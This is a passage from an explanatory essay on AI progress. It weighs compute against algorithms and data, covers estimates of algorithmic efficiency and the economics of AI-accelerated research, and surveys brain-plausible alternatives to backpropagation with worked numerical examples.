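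Byrnes himself attributes the difference mostly to the algorithms. If he is right that AGI could have the brain's ratio, training it would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP (20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s), a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cannell thinks this training would still take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs. Many companies and universities could afford that, but first somebody would have to find an algorithm that learns as much from 20 years of experience as a person does.

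## Measuring what computing power and algorithms each contribute

The forum writer lsusr thinks that finding such an algorithm is the only hard part left. In the 2021 post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, lsusr dismisses data, hardware and coding as obstacles, and guesses that a handful of scientific papers, about as long and complex as Einstein's from 1905, could set out the brain's core learning algorithm. lsusr sees no big difference in basic design between human and mouse brains, and expects language to be easy for anyone with an artificial mouse brain running on a computer. lsusr gives a better than even chance that the algorithm would run well enough on ordinary processors for a start-up to build a superintelligence.

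A commenter replied that either more hardware for existing algorithms or better algorithms for existing hardware could probably lead to superintelligence. When lsusr asked which existing algorithms might be enough, the commenter suggested "possibly GPT3 x 100". By the estimates given earlier, training GPT-4 later took about 70 times as much compute as training GPT-3, and training Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much. But developers also changed their algorithms and data, so the results don't show what more hardware alone would have done.

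### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that use more computing power win in the long run. Researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes them. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

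Algorithms still matter on this account, because people had to invent search and learning, the two kinds of method that Sutton says keep improving as compute grows. The brain's learning algorithm might be another such method, so lsusr could accept most of Sutton's essay and still think the best method is missing. Sutton doesn't claim that today's methods are enough, and he has since criticised language models. His lesson also relies on computation getting steadily cheaper, which Dettmers expects to stop.

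To make the disagreement concrete, suppose you could send AI researchers in 2008 either a warehouse of modern chips or a stack of modern papers. With only the papers, they would have to use the computers of the time. The fastest was IBM's Roadrunner, which could perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At full speed, Roadrunner could have repeated them in about 11 hours, but training GPT-3 would have taken almost ten years.

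With only the chips, the researchers would have had plenty of computation but would have had to use older methods. Their progress would have depended on how much worse those methods were.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a score that used to take 10^21, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Few people retrain old designs at modern scale, so most estimates come from models already released.

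In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate and looked for the rate that best explained each language model's performance, given its size and training data. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year, or 22,000-fold over the period. The 200% annual improvement in the retrospective on Cotra's forecast comes from this result.

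In a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews this and later work and sharply criticizes his own paper. The paper assumed that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the model's estimate for one can include the effect of the other. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower.

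Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two effects. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, using the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within a single family, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, because a developer trains a whole family in the same way. Three families gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant while b rises by that much, one can divide the training compute by

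exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k. Values of k for the three families were between 0.12 and 0.20, so estimated annual progress ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50.

Other researchers choose a capability level and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimates using this method have a median of a 16-fold reduction a year, though his overall guess is 20-fold. Such estimates are often based on only a few models, so an odd pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If progress continued at that rate for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

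Catch-up estimates can also include gains that don't help anyone build a more capable model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But developers had to train the larger model first, and the estimates usually leave out that compute.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
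|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 (catch-up) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's overall judgement, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Of these, only Ho's own guess is meant to cover all of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system. He says his guess could easily change from day to day.

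In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three annual growth factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. Effective compute then grows about 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45% of that growth, and hardware and spending for the other 55%. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, their share is 64%.

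### Improvements that depend on scale

This calculation only works if an algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs.

Researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the way it represents word order or the rule for adjusting its weights. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so moving from the best kind of network before the transformer to a modern transformer cut compute by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

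They added published estimates for three improvements that they hadn't tested:

- mixtures of experts, about twofold
- better training data, about threefold
- better ways of dividing text into tokens, about 1.6-fold.

The total came to 76-fold, while the 2024 estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold. The researchers suspected that the 290-fold gap came from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

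To check, they trained models of increasing size, up to about 29 million weights. Some were modern transformers, and others were "retro" transformers with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 form. The rest were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading design for text before the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token directly.

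The modern and retro transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the changes since 2017 saved about the same fraction of compute at every size. The LSTMs improved more slowly. They needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

A little algebra shows why the gap grows. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls as aC^(−p) for an LSTM and bC^(−q) for a transformer, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain:

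f(C) = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain increases with C. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the exponent was about a third, so ten times as much compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. Under the 2022 Chinchilla rule, described earlier, model size and the amount of text grow in equal proportion. The choice between the two recommendations makes little difference for small runs, but they diverge for large ones.

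Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the individual gains multiply. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and better data could explain some of the difference.

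There is fairly strong evidence that transformers benefit more from compute than LSTMs do, and earlier work on speech found the same. The 88% figure is much less certain. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extend the trend by five orders of magnitude. The two changes still made up most of the total when they varied the difference between the slopes by 25%. But developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The comparison also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, which nobody can confirm for many models.

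Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view and attribute most efficiency gains to many small improvements. They rely mainly on a survey of earlier work, while Gundlach's group tested the designs against each other, which is better evidence about the move from LSTMs to transformers.

### Why compute and algorithms can't be cleanly separated

If researchers had stopped inventing algorithms in 2017 but developers had kept training larger transformers, increasing their compute about fourfold a year, the transformers' advantage over LSTMs would still have grown by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. A researcher would therefore find rapid algorithmic improvement when using LSTMs as the baseline, but none when using transformers.

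Both measurements would be correct. The extra gain requires both the transformer and the larger budget, so there is no correct way to divide it between them, just as there is no correct way to divide a field's area between its length and its width. The 45% share calculated above depends on crediting all of this joint gain to algorithms.

The answer to the thought experiment also depends on scale. If researchers in 2008 had received modern chips and spent 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on an LSTM, it would have done about as well as a modern transformer trained with 4 × 10^18 FLOP. If they had received modern papers instead, they could have used the transformer, and Roadrunner could have performed those 4 × 10^18 FLOP in a little over an hour. But the papers would have helped a researcher with one graphics card much less. At 10^16 FLOP, a few hours' work for a good card of the time, they would reduce the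 computation needed only about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would provide over a decade.

These results support lsusr's case in one respect. Before 2017, someone could have scaled LSTMs and concluded that neural networks improve too slowly to be useful for general language tasks. Today's transformers might compare just as poorly with a method nobody has found. But such a method might seem unremarkable in small experiments, so researchers might need a great deal of compute to recognise it. An algorithmic overhang could then persist because researchers lack the hardware to find the algorithm, even if it needs little compute to run.

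### How much of the progress came from data

Most of these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data explains most of the total. As Ho summarises Millidge's case, developers have moved from raw web pages to text they carefully filter or generate with other models, and they pay specialist companies billions of dollars for more. Millidge thinks new algorithms have recently started to matter more, partly because reinforcement learning now works on language models. Reinforcement learning also depended on data, since the models first had to be good enough to succeed at some of the tasks.

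Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold a year.

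Their models were tiny, and the balance could be different at the frontier. A small model has little room for what it learns, so the quality of each page matters more, while a large one can take in a lot of poor text and still benefit. Patel and Han also think that the main value of better recipes was to make huge training runs possible. Large runs can fail when, for example, the updates to the weights grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. An improvement that prevents these failures saves almost nothing in a small experiment where they never occur.

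If data accounts for much of the gain, lsusr ruled it out too quickly. How much a model can learn from the internet depends heavily on which text developers choose. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and choosing better text from a fixed archive can bring only limited improvement.

### The cost of finding better algorithms

Compute could also limit progress by restricting how many ideas researchers can test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into the experiments in the original paper for each of 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

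Many of the 36 innovations needed little computation to develop. The transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations used negligible computation, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if a law had limited researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

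But among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, more than three times as much as training GPT-3 took.

The published figures also leave out failed experiments, and many papers report no full-scale test of their idea. Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training. Barnett has therefore shown that people can invent useful algorithms on modest hardware, but not that they can find out with little compute which ones are worth using.

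### Replacing experiments with thought

If compute for experiments is scarce, perhaps more or better researchers could make up for it. This question has become important because AI systems might soon supply a lot of research labour. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [½L^ρ + ½E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is labour, and E is compute for experiments. The halves give labour and compute equal weight, and the exponent ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), expresses the same thing. Labour and compute replace each other easily when σ is above 1, while research requires both when σ is below 1.

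Take ρ = −1, so that σ is ½. The formula simplifies to

Y = 2LE / (L + E)

If labour and compute both equal 1, output is 1. If labour rises to 10 while compute stays at 1, output is 20/11, or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, output approaches 2. An infinite number of researchers with a fixed stock of chips can therefore at most double the output. With other values of ρ, the result is very different:

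| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. For any negative ρ, the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 2 at ρ = −1 but 32 at ρ = −0.2, so a modest error in ρ could change the answer greatly.

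In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other, using data on staff and compute at four AI companies. The result depended on what they assumed about experiments. If progress depends on the total compute available for research, labour and compute replace each other easily. But if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, extra labour is almost useless without more compute. They couldn't tell from the data which assumption was right.

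Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue that a fixed stock of chips need not stop software from improving. With a better algorithm, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. In the example above, a threefold gain in efficiency would raise E from 1 to 3 and the maximum output from 2 to 6. Better researchers could also choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones sooner and learn more from small models. Barnett likewise expects people with little compute to look for ideas that need less of it.

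This reply is weaker if the important improvements only show up at large scale. Running a small experiment with a third of the computing power doesn't help much if its result is misleading. Nobody has yet tested how well excellent researchers could work around this problem.

Data could also be scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion in AI capabilities but probably not stop it.

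### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, or how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.
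2. The extra research effort that results from each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Nobody has measured this well.
3. The number of points gained from better algorithms. This is about 6.5 for each unit of growth on a natural logarithmic scale, or 15 points for a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. With these figures, that would require each extra point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

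As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with its later model Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. That is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. But the effect of each point seems to be growing.

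The threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Keeping their other figures the same gives:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs, from Gundlach's group) | 42% |
| 3-fold (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 15% |
| 6-fold (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 9.4% |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess) | 7.3% |

The engineers' reported gain would already be enough for acceleration with Ho's guess, but less than a quarter of what is needed with the lowest rate. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would raise every threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had increased 100-fold in six months.

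Scale-dependent algorithms add a further difficulty, because the calculation assumes that better algorithms keep helping when training compute stays fixed. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until developers get more compute, and capability stays at T². In that case, compute would be the binding constraint however clever the researchers were.

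Past progress may make this problem look worse than it is. Developers had more and more compute, so they looked for algorithms that suited large amounts of it. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that do more with a fixed amount, as university researchers with few GPUs already do. lsusr's missing algorithm, if it exists, would be of this kind.

AI systems haven't yet shown they can carry out that search. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computation per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and spending more on it kept producing results for longer.

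## Whether the learning rule must be one a brain could use

People who think AGI needs a new algorithm often expect to find it in the brain. One reason is that real neurons don't seem able to carry out backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all current AI systems. According to *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025), nobody has observed backpropagation in an animal brain. If general intelligence depends on whatever the brain does instead, developers can't reach it by scaling networks that learn by backpropagation.

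### Backpropagation on a two-weight network

Backpropagation is a method of credit assignment, which means working out which connections caused an error and should change. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = w₁x and y = w₂h

Let the input be 1, the weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.8, and the right answer 1. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
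2. Measure the error. The output minus the target is −0.6, and the loss, ½(y − 1)², is 0.18.
3. Find the derivative for w₂. A small increase in w₂ raises the output by h = 0.5 times as much, so ∂L/∂w₂ = −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30.
4. Pass the error back to the hidden unit. A small increase in h raises the output by w₂ = 0.8 times as much, so the hidden unit's share of the error is −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48.
5. Find the derivative for w₁. This is the hidden unit's error times the input, or −0.48 × 1 = −0.48.
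6. Change both weights. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.548 and w₂ to 0.83.

The output for the same input is now about 0.455, and the loss has fallen to 0.149. In a deeper network, the program repeats step 4 for each layer, multiplying the errors in one layer by the weights that connect it to the layer before. If the units apply a function f to their inputs, the program also multiplies by the slope of f.

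One backward pass gives the derivative for every weight. A cruder method would change one weight at a time and rerun the network to see whether the loss fell. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so this would take 175 billion forward passes per training step.

### Why neurons seem unable to do it

Neuroscientists began objecting to backpropagation soon after it became popular in 1986. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues review the main objections in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018).

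Step 4 above multiplies the error by w₂. A synapse carries signals in only one direction, so in a brain the error would have to return through a different synapse that also had a strength of 0.8. When the forward synapse changed to 0.83, the backward one would have to change to match. Researchers call this the weight transport problem, and they know of no mechanism that would keep billions of such pairs equal.

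Backpropagation's errors can also be negative, like the hidden unit's error of −0.48, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. Bartunov and colleagues consider this one of the weaker objections, and a brain could avoid the problem by using separate cells for positive and negative errors. They are more concerned that backpropagation's errors adjust the weights without affecting the activity of the units they pass through. Known feedback signals in the brain do change how neurons fire.

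Timing is another difficulty. Updating w₂ requires the hidden activity of 0.5, so the network has to store that number until the error arrives. It then has to run a backward phase in which its connections carry errors instead of ordinary signals. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) notes that real circuits operate continuously, with no clear division between using what they have learned and learning from errors.

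### Rules that avoid some of these problems

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed, sends the error back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. If the feedback weight in the example is 0.3, the hidden unit's error is −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18, so w₁ rises only to 0.518. The other weight still rises to 0.83, and the new output is 0.430. The network still moves in the right direction, but it learns more slowly than with backpropagation.

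A random feedback weight could also have the wrong sign. With a feedback weight of −0.3, w₁ falls to 0.482. If training continues, w₁ drops below zero, which reverses the direction in which w₂ changes. The output first falls to about −0.4, then recovers as w₂ shrinks and becomes negative too. The network then reaches the target with weights of about −1.1 and −0.9. The forward weight now has the same sign as the feedback weight, and this alignment gives the method its name.

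Something similar happens in larger networks. *Forward Target Propagation* (2025) measured it for a related method that also uses a fixed random feedback matrix. The method's updates to the hidden layers started at about 90 degrees to backpropagation's, meaning the two were unrelated, and the angle shrank steadily during training.

Target propagation sends back a desired activity instead of an error. A second set of weights learns to undo what each layer does. In the example, the exact inverse of the last layer divides by 0.8, so a target of 1 at the output becomes a target of 1.25 at the hidden unit. The first weight can then change to bring h closer to 1.25, using only information available at that unit. Because learned inverses are imperfect, a version called difference target propagation sets the hidden target to

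h + g(target) − g(y)

where g is the learned inverse. When the output is already correct, the last two terms cancel and the hidden unit stays the same, however poor the inverse is. A remaining weakness is that every picture of a dog has the same target output, so the inverse has little information from which to work out what the hidden units should do for a particular picture.

Equilibrium propagation, introduced by Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio in 2017, works in networks whose activity settles into a state of low energy, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The network first settles freely. Then a weak force of strength β pulls its output towards the right answer, and it settles again. With C for the cost of a wrong output and F = E + βC for the total energy, the derivative of the cost for each weight w is approximately

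(1/β) × (∂F/∂w in the nudged state − ∂F/∂w in the free state)

The error travels as a small change in ordinary activity, so it needs no separate path. But the network has to store its first state, and in the usual designs each pair of units must have equally strong connections in both directions. Bartunov and colleagues also think any such settling process is probably too slow for a brain that has to act in real time.

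Predictive coding began as a theory of how the brain works. In the form used for machine learning, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and error units hold the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. During training, the program fixes the output at the right answer, and the other activities adjust to minimize the sum of squared errors. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity on one side of it and the error on the other, both of which are available at a synapse. Adjusting the activities is less local, according to *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025), because each neuron needs a weighted sum of other neurons' errors. These errors normally return through the same weights that made the predictions, so the weight transport problem remains.

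Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm has no backward path. Each layer has a measure called goodness, such as the sum of its squared activities. The layer adjusts its own weights to raise its goodness for real examples and lower it for false ones, such as a picture with the wrong label. In the two-weight network, the hidden unit has a goodness of 0.5² = 0.25, and training on a real example would raise w₁ regardless of w₂. This makes the method simple, but a layer gets no information about which outputs would help later layers.

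| Rule | Needs copies of the forward weights | Needs a path for signed errors | Needs separate phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback alignment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target propagation | No | No | Yes |
| Equilibrium propagation | Usually | No | Yes |
| Predictive coding | Usually | Yes, though its errors also change activity | Usually, to let activity settle |
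| Forward-forward | No | No | Two forward passes |

### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

Predictive coding can produce almost the same weight changes as backpropagation, or quite different ones, depending on how the right answer enters the network. Suppose the program clamps the output of the two-weight network to 1. The hidden activity then settles at the value that minimises

½(h − 0.5)² + ½(1 − 0.8h)²

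which is about 0.79. The remaining errors are 0.29 at the hidden unit and 0.37 at the output. The first weight changes by 0.29 × 1 = 0.29 times the step size, and the second by 0.37 × 0.79 = 0.29. Backpropagation would change them by 0.48 and 0.30.

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, replace the clamp with equilibrium propagation's weak nudge and divide the resulting errors by β. As β approaches zero, the activities stay close to their forward values and the weight changes become equal to backpropagation's. Applying this to the example gives:

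| Method | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Feedback alignment, feedback weight 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Predictive coding, output clamped | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Predictive coding, nudged with β = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Predictive coding, nudged with β = 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

With clamping, by contrast, the weight changes don't in general follow the gradient of any loss, even if the program moves the output only slightly towards the target.

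The program can also match backpropagation exactly by keeping every prediction at its forward-pass value while the errors settle. The output error is then 0.6 and the hidden error is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the same as in backpropagation apart from the sign convention. But this requires the network to store its forward activity, which was one of the objections to backpropagation.

### Tests on images

Bartunov and colleagues ran the first large test of such rules on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They avoided convolutional networks because a brain has no known way to make many neurons share exactly the same weights. They used networks in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture through its own weights. They chose network designs that suited target propagation and tuned the settings separately for each rule.

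On the easier datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), some of the alternatives came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet they all did badly:

| Rule | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71.4% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% |
| Difference target propagation, best version | 98.3% |
| Simplified version with no backpropagation | 99.3% |

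Random guessing would get 99.9% wrong. The backpropagation result was also poor by the standards of the time, partly because of the restriction on sharing weights. Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to rule out target propagation, since researchers had spent years finding designs and settings that suit backpropagation.

Kerjan and colleagues came much closer in 2026. They trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet with the nudging method. It misclassified 33.8% of pictures, compared with 32.4% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 13.2% of pictures, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation.

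The gap between backpropagation and the best alternative therefore shrank from about 22 percentage points to 1.5. But Kerjan's group allowed convolutions, which Bartunov's had ruled out, and their best method compares one state nudged towards the answer with another nudged away from it. A simpler version, which needs only one nudged state per picture and is easier to imagine in a brain, misclassified 34.7% of the pictures.

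Deep networks have been persistently hard to train with predictive coding. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, report that performance falls in networks with more than about seven layers, because errors concentrate near the output and early layers get almost no signal. Researchers have partly overcome this. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with 15 hidden layers that came close to backpropagation's performance on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports training networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks.

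Forward-forward learning is further behind. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, found that networks trained by backpropagation classified 95 to 96% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while goodness-based versions of the forward-forward algorithm got 31 to 42%. Some versions do better, including one in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) that got 73% on a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

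Wu and colleagues also tested how much of the gap comes from keeping learning local. They divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let gradients flow only within each block. Accuracy was 53% with one layer per block, 76% with two blocks of six layers, and 79% with a single block of twelve. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%. Most of the 33-point gap therefore came from cutting the gradient between layers, and about seven points from using goodness as the goal.

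They suggest two reasons. Each layer has to learn from inputs that keep shifting as the layers before it change. In deep networks, the layers also come to represent different pictures in increasingly similar ways, and training for goodness doesn't push them to recover the lost distinctions. With backpropagation, losing a distinction that the output depends on increases the error, which then pushes the earlier layers to restore it. The mathematical proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold throughout a long training run, but the block experiment doesn't depend on those assumptions.

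### Tests on language models

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on transformers trained to predict text. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 28 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. In the last column, each layer itself learns to predict the next token.

| Weights | Backpropagation | Forward-forward | Layer-by-layer prediction |
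|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 516 | 166 |
| 30 million | 48 | 275 | 64 |
| 51 million | 39 | 256 | 54 |
| 124 million | 28 | 258 | 42 |

Both alternatives fall proportionally further behind as the models grow. The forward-forward model did not improve with the last increase in size, even though it was also trained on more than twice as much text. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results can't show what would happen at the scale of GPT-3, but the trend counts against the hope that scale will fix the problem.

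In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to matching backpropagation in a large language model. They trained transformers with up to 2 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. They split each 24-layer model into two or four modules and passed no gradient between them. Each module learned to predict the next token using a recent copy of the final module's output weights.

At 2 billion weights, perplexity on a standard test was 21.6 with two modules and 22.2 with four, compared with 20.9 for backpropagation. Average scores on six other language tests were within one percentage point. With four modules, the perplexity gap narrowed from 11% to 6% as the models grew. By the Chinchilla rule, though, fully training the largest model would take about 40 billion tokens, so backpropagation might gain more from full training.

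It isn't obvious that a brain could use SOLO, because backpropagation still runs through the 6 or 12 layers inside each module, and copying the output weights is a form of weight transport. Yin and colleagues developed the method to save memory when training on many chips, not to imitate the brain. Their result shows that a good language model can be trained without a single gradient running through the whole network, but it gives little evidence on whether such a model can be trained without any backpropagation.

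Salvatori and Forasassi trained a small transformer entirely by predictive coding. They connected its last hidden layer back to its first, so that activity circulates many times through a short loop and errors never cross many layers. On two text collections, the transformer matched a network of the same size and shape trained with more conventional gradients. They describe these collections as the largest language datasets anyone has used with predictive coding, but the datasets are far smaller than those used for commercial models.

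Text adds a further problem, because errors have to pass back through earlier moments as well as earlier layers. A brain would need some record of its past activity to do this. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) tests leaving out this backward pass through time when training a language model with some brain-like features. The model could still predict text to some extent, but it could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. Its loss on English text rose from about 0.65 to between 0.75 and 1.05. The design hadn't been adapted to work without the backward pass, so better results may be possible.

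The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) finds the same pattern across the field. Researchers have invented many new kinds of network, but the largest ones still learn by backpropagation or something close to it. Al Mubasher and Awad attribute this partly to hardware. GPUs are designed for large, dense calculations, and rules that make many small local changes use them inefficiently. These tests could therefore understate how good a rule is. But inefficient use of hardware can't explain why forward-forward models had higher perplexity after training on the same amount of text.

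### If the brain approximates backpropagation

The alternatives to backpropagation that have done best on images are those that come closest to computing its gradient, which makes it more believable that the brain does something similar. Bartunov and colleagues, like Byrnes, infer from the wide range of tasks people can learn that the brain has a general learning algorithm. Backpropagation is the only algorithm known to train large networks well on such a wide range of tasks, and predictive coding can approximate it using mostly local information.

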